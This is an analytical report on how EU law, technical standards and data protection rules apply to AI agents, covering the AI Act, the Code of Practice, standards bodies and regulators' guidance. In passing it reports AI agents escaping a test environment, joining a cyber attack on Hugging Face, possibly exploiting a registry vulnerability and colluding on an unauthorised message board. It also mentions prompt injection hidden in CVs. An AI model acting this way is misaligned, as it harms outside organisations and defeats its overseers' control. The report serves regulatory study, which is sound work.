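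Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. An assessment before sale is of limited value if the agent later acts differently and its provider cannot find out why. The conclusion does not cover every high-risk agent, because a provider could limit what an agent learns from its work and record any changes. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

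Human oversight raises a similar problem. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them, and deployers must assign this job to competent staff. Gardhouse and colleagues find this approach ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. But the Act does not require a person to approve every step, so the NCSC's "human on the loop" arrangement might be enough if the person watching can follow what the agent is doing. The greater weakness for now is that these duties cover only high-risk systems and will not apply for another year. Until then, companies that run agents have mostly voluntary guidance on oversight.

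### Must an agent say that it is an AI?

The Act's transparency rules already apply. Under Article 50, providers must design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission has explained in some detail how this rule applies to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. When the office agent writes to a supplier's accountant, the message should disclose that an AI sent it and that the AI acts for the manufacturer.

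The requirement to name the manufacturer goes beyond the text of Article 50, which only requires that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission argues that people who delegate authority to an agent should remain accountable for what it does. This is sensible, because an accountant who receives an odd request from an agent needs to know whom to call. But the requirement comes from non-binding guidelines, and a court could read the article more narrowly.

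The duty does not cover background exchanges between machines if the results are not meant to reach a person. The software company often cannot know whether a person or another program will answer the agent's message. The Commission therefore wants agents to identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. They should also identify themselves to their own users at important steps, such as when asking for authorisation.

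If an employee properly reviews a draft and sends it herself, no disclosure is necessary. It isn't enough that somebody could have reviewed it. Personal AI agents are also covered, because the duty falls on the provider. A person who uses an agent privately has no duties as a deployer, but the company that sells it to her must still make it identify itself to others.

### What does the Code of Practice ask about loss of control?

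The Act states the duties for models with systemic risk in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must demonstrate it another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies have to evaluate the model with tools and scaffolding, over sequences of actions, because single questions reveal little about what an agent could do. Companies also have to consider whether a model could collude with other AI systems. This requirement looks far-sighted now that agents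 at OpenAI have organised themselves on an unauthorised message board.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If not, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Independent evaluators take part, but the company keeps much of the discretion. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this discretion, along with industry's influence on standards, could weaken the constraints on agents.

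The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) distinguishes risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must assign each responsibility and provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for it. Clearer responsibilities might have helped OpenAI act on the warning signs it missed before the Hugging Face attack.

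The Act itself requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code gives signatories five days to file a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cyber security breach. The Commission has published a reporting form and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

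### The incident at RubyGems

In May 2026 some of OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share Ruby software. The registry accepted no new accounts for four days from 12 May, and it deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose its agents' role at the time. After independent security researchers published their account on 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry.

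Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers a case in which OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into a message board. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI had reported a different incident, the Hugging Face attack, and Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly.

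It is less certain whether OpenAI broke the law. Soares describes the report as required, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The facts are also in dispute. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI says it could not confirm this and that the agents were doing "harmless tasks" and gathering public information. If the researchers are right, the case looks much more like the cyber attacks that the Code is meant to cover. It also matters when OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, since it could not have reported the incident before then.

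The reporting duty has a practical weakness because the provider is the first to judge how serious an incident is and usually holds most of the evidence. The authorities needed outside researchers to bring the Hugging Face incident to light. A clearer threshold would help, such as one covering any unauthorised use of another organisation's systems, however harmless the provider thought it. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

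### What can the AI Office do?

The reporting duty applied in May, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could not enforce it until 2 August. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and that companies that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The office can also ask companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

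The office began by requesting information from providers of the most advanced models about external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about their incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This account comes from Bertuzzi's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that the office had sent requests, but did not name the companies.

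Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, wrote on LinkedIn that information requests alone "are not enough to enforce the AI Act". That is true, but a regulator has to collect evidence before it can impose a fine. Requests were probably as much as anyone could expect two months after the powers began.

Staffing may be a more lasting problem. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. METR's study of a single week at OpenAI took three researchers six days, while the AI Office has to cover every provider of advanced models, some of which will contest its findings. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or expertise. The Commission is seeking outside help, including through a tender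 for evaluating the safety and security of agents.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market (first supplies it in the EU) or puts it into service. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, states this without qualification in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the Commission told Soares that the duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", and it insists that it has "everything in place".

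The Act gives some support to the Commission's reading. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the main condition for systemic risk, and this can happen before release. It would also be odd if a company had to manage a model's risks only after selling it, since many of the important decisions come earlier.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, disagrees that the matter is settled. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as "placing on the market", so using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. One way to reconcile the two positions is to read the Act as letting the Commission examine how a company developed and tested a model once the company sells it. That reading would not cover models that a company never releases.

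*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models involved in the Hugging Face attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it would be hard to invoke the exclusion for work done before a model is placed on the market. It is harder to determine whether the exclusion covers the unreleased model.

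The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside a laboratory. A court would have to stretch the phrase to cover agents that escaped from a simulated test and reached real companies by accident.

Even if the duties apply during testing, the strongest remedies may not help much. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects its sale, but has little effect on a model that runs only on its developer's own computers. Benifei's description of the office's powers has the same limit, since it refers to dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a company could say it had shut down the model and switched to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has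 fixed its safety problems. The power to impose such limits would have been more useful in the incidents of 2026 than the power to recall a model.

The Commission therefore has a good case for models already on sale and a weaker one for models that stay inside a company. No court has ruled on the question, so the Commission is too confident when it says that everything is in place.

### Who is responsible when several firms build one agent?

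Even for an agent on the open market, the duties can be hard to divide among the companies involved. The developer of the office agent's model cannot foresee every tool that customers will connect to it. The software company knows the tools but cannot inspect the model, and the manufacturer may understand neither. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in knowledge, and that the Act rests on the wrong assumption that a product's boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after sale.

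In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight towards the "orchestration layer", where several agents interact. The proposal fits the Australian Signals Directorate's emphasis on the harness. The Act already makes the provider of a high-risk agent responsible for the whole system, including the harness, so the proposal would add most for agents that are not high-risk. Companies that build harnesses for those agents currently have transparency duties under the Act but hardly any safety duties.

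Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises an agent if one company provides both the agent and its model, while national authorities supervise most others. For the office agent, the AI Office would deal with the model's developer and a national authority with the software company. After an accident, the two regulators would first have to agree on where the fault lay. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own model, took six weeks to correct its account of what caused its incidents. EUbusiness also notes that effective enforcement depends on member states designating and adequately funding and staffing national authorities.

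### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation to victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation, and it treats software as a product. A claimant has to show that a defect caused the damage but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

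Gori pointed out to Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. That defence makes sense for stolen goods. For an agent that breaks out of a test, he asks whether the company need only say that it did not want this to happen, or whether somebody should examine what it did to prevent it. The second approach is better, because otherwise poor containment could help a company avoid paying. Under either approach, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face, since only individuals can claim. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a business that loses money because its agent paid the wrong account would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

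## Which technical standards for agents exist or are being written?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk agent must make it robust, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act does not specify how to test robustness or which events to log. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, which engineers need to build a compliant product. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The first standard they finished covers how a provider manages its work and has little to do with how an agent behaves. ETSI, a third European organisation, has published a security standard for AI systems in general. The International Telecommunication Union has the largest programme of texts written specifically for agents, but had approved none of them by late June 2026.

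### How a European standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, and its amended request in 2025 covered the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Experts in the joint committee JTC 21 write the drafts. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment through a national standards body, and normally to a formal vote before publication.

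Publication alone gives a standard no special legal effect. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes a standard at this stage as voluntary guidance. The Commission next checks the text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the standard can then rely on the presumption of conformity. The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still ask questions and try to show that the company does not comply.

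The presumption of conformity also applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex shows which clauses of the standard correspond to which requirements. A provider that follows a standard on quality management gains no presumption that its agent resists prompt injection. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

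The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered in JTC 21 as observers without votes. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. In 2016 the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials, that the Commission must monitor such standards work in detail.

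The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, which argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The group had asked the Commission which organisations JTC 21's experts work for. The Commission answered that it held no documents showing this, although it has a duty of detailed monitoring. It does receive a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC involve small companies and civil society. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

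*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a European Commission proposal to replace the regulation that governs European standards. The proposal would add requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, but it still has to pass through the EU's legislative process.

### The AI Act standards are late

The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. It covers governance, documentation and control over a product's life cycle. It became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers of high-risk AI systems can use it to show that they meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires them to have a quality management system.

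*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) says that the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated for a quality management standard. EN 18286 should make a provider more likely to notice that its agent has begun to misbehave and to have somebody responsible for fixing it, but the technical tests have to come from the other standards.

Most of those were still drafts at the end of 2025, when the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described them. The first three columns below follow the newsletter, and the fourth applies each draft to an agent that ranks job applicants.

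| Draft | Subject | Stage in December 2025 | Use for a recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Public enquiry (since published and cited) | The provider's procedures for design, changes and records |
| Risk management | Finding and reducing risks | Over 400 requests for reconsideration under review | Deciding which of the agent's tools could harm applicants |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected in January 2026 | Recording the agent's steps and letting a recruiter stop it |
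| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected in February 2026 | Checking that small changes to a CV do not upset the ranking |
| Cybersecurity | Protection from attack | Full redraft after a critical Commission review | Resisting instructions hidden in a CV |
| Datasets and bias | Quality of data and unfair results | Working drafts expected by early 2026 | Checking the data and rankings for discrimination |
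| Conformity assessment | Checking that a system meets the Act | Enquiry planned by February 2026 | Proving compliance before sale |

Commission officials told a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025 that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. The committee is also large, with about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for that meeting, and it works by consensus, which can take a long time when a single draft draws hundreds of objections. The cybersecurity draft was delayed further because the Commission found it was not yet good enough to serve as a harmonised standard.

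CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version of the standard. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it is bad for a fast-moving subject such as agents, because if someone pointed out in 2026 that a draft handled agents poorly, the problem might not be corrected until the next version.

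The delay also affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that postponed the high-risk rules, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once standards and other support were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which give JTC 21 more time. If JTC 21 misses those dates, providers will have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

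### Do the AI Act standards deal with agents?

None of the JTC 21 projects that ETUC lists is specifically about agents, because the Commission's request is organised by the articles of the Act, and the Act has no article on agents. An agent in a high-risk use therefore comes under the same standards as any other high-risk system.

Some of these standards should apply quite well to agents. A standard for logging can cover an agent's tool calls, and one for human oversight can require a working stop button. JTC 21 also planned to start a catalogue of risks in 2026, which would be an obvious place to describe prompt injection and excessive permissions.

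The work on accuracy fits agents less well, because JTC 21's more detailed evaluation projects concern computer vision and language processing and measure the quality of a system's results. An agent can produce a good result by unacceptable means. Many of OpenAI's agents already had the correct string of text when they joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a test of their answers alone would have passed them. A standard for agents would need to evaluate the whole sequence of actions, including those the task did not require.

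JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on how its standards relate to one another and to the Act. The report could help providers find the relevant clauses, but it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

### ETSI's security standard

ETSI published EN 304 223 in January 2026. *TC SAI*, the page of ETSI's committee on securing AI, describes the standard as baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It began as a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025 and took to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also worked on the code. ETSI issued a technical specification first and then the full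 European standard.

The standard has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Make staff aware of AI security threats. 2. Design for security as well as function. 3. Assess threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. |
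| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected. |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. |

The second principle is probably the most useful for agents. In the British code, it includes least privilege, the rule that an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. Under the code, developers and operators should also assess the risk of granting those permissions.

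The fourth principle calls for designs that let people oversee the system and assess its output. The seventh covers tools from other suppliers. The eighth covers prompts, so a company should know what instructions its agent had when something went wrong. Under the twelfth, operators log what the system and its users do and look for unexpected behaviour.

These principles apply to any AI system and leave some problems with agents unsolved. Restricting an agent's permissions does not determine how it proves whom it represents, or how much of its authority it may pass to a second agent. Two companies could both follow EN 304 223 and still have agents that cannot verify each other's credentials. The six cyber security agencies give a more specific recommendation, which is to check authorisation afresh for every request.

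ETSI treats the standard as a starting point for agents. Its security conference in October 2026 had a 20-minute session with Scott Cadzow, a consultant who has contributed to ETSI's work since 1995. The programme entry, ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2026), gives the subject as "setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". "Baseline" is a sensible description, because a company should follow these principles before giving an agent access to its bank account, but following them would not be enough.

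EN 304 223 also lacks the legal effect of a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, and JTC 21 is writing its own cybersecurity standard in response. The two standards will partly overlap. A provider can use ETSI's standard now, since many of the same precautions will probably be necessary later, but following it may not be enough to comply with the Act.

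ETSI's committee also lists two documents on a common format for reporting AI incidents. A shared format would help authorities compare reports from several companies about similar behaviour. It would not resolve the disagreement over whether OpenAI had to report the RubyGems case.

### The ITU's programme on agents

Governments and companies both take part in the ITU's standards work. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's Study Group 17, complained early in 2026 that "we have absolutely no model" for securing agents in an interoperable way. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, he compares the size of the task to that of the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model, the reference scheme for computer networks from the 1980s. The comparison is less encouraging than he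 may have intended, because although engineers still learn the OSI model, the internet runs on a rival set of protocols that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains.

By June 2026, ITU-T Study Group 17 had 25 work items on agents, 17 of them new that month. Only one had reached determination, the stage at which the group considers a text mature enough to send to member states for consultation before approval. That text, X.sr-AI, sets security requirements for AI systems generally and is meant to support the later work on agents.

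Six of the items concern digital identity. Ordinary login systems were made for people, devices and applications, and they do not easily show that an agent is acting for a particular person with limited authority. One planned item is a common data model that would link an agent's identity to whoever controls it, to its model and to the policies it must follow. If a manufacturer's agent ordered parts from a supplier's agent, the supplier could read those details in the same format no matter which company built the manufacturer's agent.

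Another project would add an "accountability manifest", a cryptographically protected declaration of what an agent's operator intends it to do and within what limits. Each agent in a chain could then check that the one before it had not exceeded its mandate. This would address a weakness in the six agencies' procurement example, where other agents trusted the procurement agent simply because its identity was genuine. The manifest would not stop a fraudulent payment that fell within the declared limits. The operator would also have to define those limits more precisely than an instruction like "handle our purchasing" does.

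The remaining items are mostly about security. One covers agents' calls to tools and other agents, and another covers the data an agent handles while planning, remembering and acting. A third is a technical report on weaknesses in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, including prompt injection, poisoned memory and compromised components. Standards bodies rarely study one product so closely, but engineers can test their requirements against a concrete system.

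The group has also created a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agentic AI (FG-TIDA). It is to work on terminology, trust models and an "identity stack", the layers of technology that establish who or what an agent is. The study group scheduled the focus group's launch for 9 July 2026 and its first meeting for the autumn, provisionally in Paris. A second meeting is due on 19 January 2027. Focus groups are open to people outside the ITU's membership and prepare material for the study groups, which write the Recommendations.

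Several of the 25 items look similar. The list includes both "security requirements and guidelines for AI agent" and "security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agent", and two separate items apply decentralised identity systems to agents. Some may merge or disappear. The group knows it may also be duplicating work elsewhere. It asked the IETF to compare the two organisations' projects by 31 August 2026, and proposed one of its identity items as a first candidate for a common approach.

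### ISO and IEC: vocabulary, logging and oversight

National standards bodies also work through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, writes general standards on terminology, management and evaluation. At the end of 2025, ETUC's list of recent SC 42 ballots included nothing specifically on agents, as with JTC 21.

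Three projects come close to being standards for agents. ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight, and the ballot on its draft was to close in February 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 describes how AI systems should log events, and its enquiry was due to end the same month. ISO/IEC 42109 collects examples of people and machines working together on tasks. SC 42 is also adding generative AI to its standard on concepts and terminology, which might eventually reduce the number of competing definitions of an agent.

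Much of the overlap with JTC 21 is deliberate, since the European committee uses international standards where it can. ISO and IEC lead the joint work on the logging standard. But international standards do not always satisfy EU law. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, does not meet all of the Act's requirements for quality management, so JTC 21 also had to write EN 18286. A multinational company may need to follow both.

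### The IETF and W3C: agents on the web

The IETF writes the internet's technical protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) does similar work for the web. Governments have less direct influence over either body than over the ITU. People join the IETF as individuals, while the W3C's members are mainly companies and other organisations.

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, the identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) describes two IETF groups whose work affects agents. The first, AI Preferences, is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, such as for training. It does not try to enforce those preferences or identify visitors. The second, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for websites to identify automated programs. A program would sign its requests with a secret key, and the site would use the matching public key to verify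 the sender.

Signatures would make it harder for a malicious program to pose as a well-known company's agent, and easier for a site to trace the operator of an agent that misbehaves. The NCSC's advice that outsiders should be able to recognise an agent's traffic serves the same purpose. But a valid signature does not show that a customer authorised a purchase or that the agent understood her correctly, so a shop would need further evidence before accepting a large order.

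To book a hotel room, an agent must first find a service that can take the booking and learn how to communicate with it. A W3C community group on agent protocols is looking at how agents could find, identify and work with one another. Anyone may join the group, and its reports are proposals, not W3C standards.

Flanagan finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the W3C than one might expect. The ITU's identity work is more likely to overlap with the IETF's, since both have to establish which agent is making a request. They differ mostly in scale. The IETF's Web Bot Auth covers visits to websites, while the ITU wants a system of identity and trust that works across networks, industries and countries. Web Bot Auth is easier to finish, and websites could adopt it without waiting for governments to agree on the ITU's system.

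### Is there still no consensus standard for agents?

Craig Schlenoff, who heads the NIST division responsible for AI standards, told a conference of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) that "no consensus standards yet exist for agents" (*The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, 2026). A consensus standard is one that a standards organisation adopts by general agreement among the interested parties. The statement appears under February 2026 on a timeline in his slides, although other slides include figures from July.

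ETSI had already published EN 304 223 by February, so Schlenoff presumably meant standards written specifically for agents. Later events largely support his claim in that sense, since the ITU had approved none of its agent items by the end of June and the two European standards completed in 2026 cover AI systems in general. Flanagan lists several other organisations working on AI standards, including the engineering association IEEE and the OpenID Foundation, which specialises in digital identity. A narrow specification may well arrive before the ITU's broader framework, given how many groups are involved.

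Schlenoff also warned that governance designed for predictive AI is "brittle" when applied to agents. That is a fair objection to relying on general standards alone, but a company buying an agent today can still require its supplier to follow EN 304 223 for security and EN 18286 for quality management. The company will have to write its own contract terms on which actions the agent may take, how the agent proves its authority and whether it may delegate a task to another agent.

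## How do European and UK privacy regulators apply data protection law to agents?

A contract between a company and its supplier gives little protection to the other people whose emails an agent reads, but data protection law is binding and does protect them. It applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Even reading an email by computer counts as processing. The main statute in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU and has since amended it. In both places, fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

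The GDPR dates from 2016 and does not mention AI agents. Regulators in the UK (the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO), France (CNIL) and Spain (AEPD) published material in 2026 on how its principles apply to agents. Their publications so far are advice or early thinking, but the law itself is already in force.

### One inbox and many people's data

Suppose a manager at a property company connects an agent to her work inbox and calendar and tells it to handle enquiries about a flat to let. The agent reads the applicants' emails, answers their questions and books viewings.

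The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, here the property company, and it has most of the legal duties. The firm that supplies the agent is normally a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. If the supplier also keeps the emails to train its next model, it has chosen its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. The agent cannot be a controller or a processor, because it is not a person or an organisation in law.

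The roles become harder to assign when the agent sends an applicant's details to an outside service that nobody at the company selected, such as a credit checker. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, reports that the Spanish authority wants a specific analysis of roles in such cases and expects the controller to design and document the data flows. In practice, the company has to decide in advance which services its agent may use.

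Purpose limitation means that an organisation must collect data for a specified purpose and not reuse it for an incompatible one. If an agent handling applications to rent a flat adds one applicant to a list of tradesmen because he is a plumber, that probably breaks this rule. An instruction like "deal with my inbox" hardly specifies a purpose. The ICO's January 2026 report, *Tech futures: Agentic AI*, lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agents.

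Under data minimisation, the company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. To book a viewing, the agent needs to know when the manager is free, but not that she is at a hospital on Thursday or what is in ten years of old correspondence. Minimisation calls for the same narrow access as least privilege, but it applies even if nobody attacks the system.

Some of the emails contain special category data, the legal term for information about health, religion or other sensitive matters. An applicant may write that she uses a wheelchair, or the agent could infer an illness from a question about the distance to a dialysis clinic. The company needs an additional legal justification to use such data, and it may not know that its agent has made the inference.

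The manager cannot consent on behalf of the people who write to her. The company therefore needs another legal basis for letting the agent read their messages, most likely its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the effects on those people. It also has to tell them what it does with their data. A notice in the advertisement would reach most applicants, but not a former partner whose debts an applicant describes in her email. The company may not have to inform him if doing so would take disproportionate effort, so his best protection is probably an agent that does not store the passage.

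Accuracy is a particular problem for an agent with memory. If it confuses two applicants with the same surname and records that the wrong one owes rent, it may rely on that record for months. The company must take reasonable steps to correct the error, but it can't do so until someone notices it.

Finally, a rejected applicant can ask for a copy of her data and, in many cases, ask for it to be erased. Deleting her emails is not enough if the agent has summarised them in its memory, recorded them in a log and passed them to the credit checker. The right to erasure has limits, and the company could keep what it needs to defend itself against a discrimination claim. The company can answer either request properly only if it knows where all the copies are.

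If the manager used the same agent purely for her private life, she would have no duties under the GDPR, which exempts personal and household activity. The exemption does not cover the company that runs the agent for her.

### When must a person be able to step in?

The property company now lets the agent reject applicants whose income looks too low. EU and UK law have special rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a home very likely qualifies, but offering her a viewing on Tuesday instead of Monday does not, unless the flat is let to someone else before she sees it.

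EU law allows such automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The UK has loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to the law firm Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the new provisions were in force by February 2026. A British company can now rely on its legitimate interests for many of these decisions, although tighter limits remain for special category data. An agent that complies with UK law could therefore still break EU law.

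UK companies still have to provide safeguards. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* tells organisations to consider how a decision affects people, how to tell them about the automation, how they can contest the result and how a human can intervene "effectively and meaningfully". A manager who approves a list of forty rejections without opening an application has not intervened meaningfully. Approval of payments can be just as cursory, but under data protection law a cursory review can also change which rules apply, because a decision without meaningful human involvement counts as fully automated.

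These rules fit a single decision, such as refusing a loan, better than an agent's series of small ones. The property company's agent chooses whose email to answer first, which questions to ask and whom to offer early viewings. No single step looks significant, but together the steps may determine who gets the flat. A company should assess the whole series, because otherwise it could avoid the safeguards by splitting one important decision into many minor ones.

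### What the ICO, the AEPD and CNIL have published

The ICO's January report came first. It describes early-stage thinking, and the ICO tells readers not to treat it as guidance. Its main finding is that an agent's design, including the choice of data and tools and the controls around them, affects how the law applies. The ICO considers a system poorly implemented if, for example, it has no clear purpose, connects to databases it does not need or cannot be stopped. The ICO also sees possible benefits, including agents that help people manage their privacy.

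Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, followed on 18 February with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), 71 pages of guidance for controllers and processors. According to Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), adding an agent to an existing process will often change the data processing enough that a company must reassess its compliance. The property company may have documented years ago how its staff handle applications, but that record would not have covered software that remembers applicants and contacts outside services.

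The AEPD's recommendations are unusually technical. Pearl Cohen, a law firm, groups them into governance, continuous testing, data minimisation, control of memory, and safeguards on automation. The governance measures include accepting that an agent may fail and strengthening the role of the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on compliance. Minimisation includes filtering data before the agent receives it and replacing names with codes. The safeguards include limits on autonomy and a list of approved services, which would have excluded the unknown credit checker in the example. The authority does not oppose agents, and it thinks well-designed ones can strengthen compliance, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection*.

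On 20 July, CNIL published a note with France's Council for AI and Digital Technology (CIANum). One part covers the opacity of agents' decisions, blurred responsibility and data security, and another covers how to make the GDPR's principles effective (CNIL, 2026). The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's summary of the note calls CNIL's ideas preliminary and says regulation did not anticipate this precise situation. CNIL is also concerned that users may lose control of their data as an agent builds a detailed picture of them and shares it with several other agents. On 5 August, CNIL added a non-binding article on measures for complying with the GDPR, according to TrustArc (2026), a company that sells privacy software.

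| Authority | Responsibility | Memory and logs | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO (UK) | Stays with the organisations that develop, deploy or integrate agents | Seeks evidence on tamper-evident logs and on keeping users' data apart | Clear purposes, necessary data only, a way to monitor and stop the agent |
| AEPD (Spain) | The controller documents data flows and analyses each party's role | Separate memory compartments, cleaning of stored data, strict retention periods | Reassess existing processing, test continuously, approve services in advance |
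| CNIL (France) | Warns that it becomes blurred among many parties | Warns that persistent memory weakens users' control | Make GDPR principles effective and adapt advice to each sector |

The Spanish guidance is probably the most useful of these for a company building an agent now, because an engineer can turn much of it into settings and tests.

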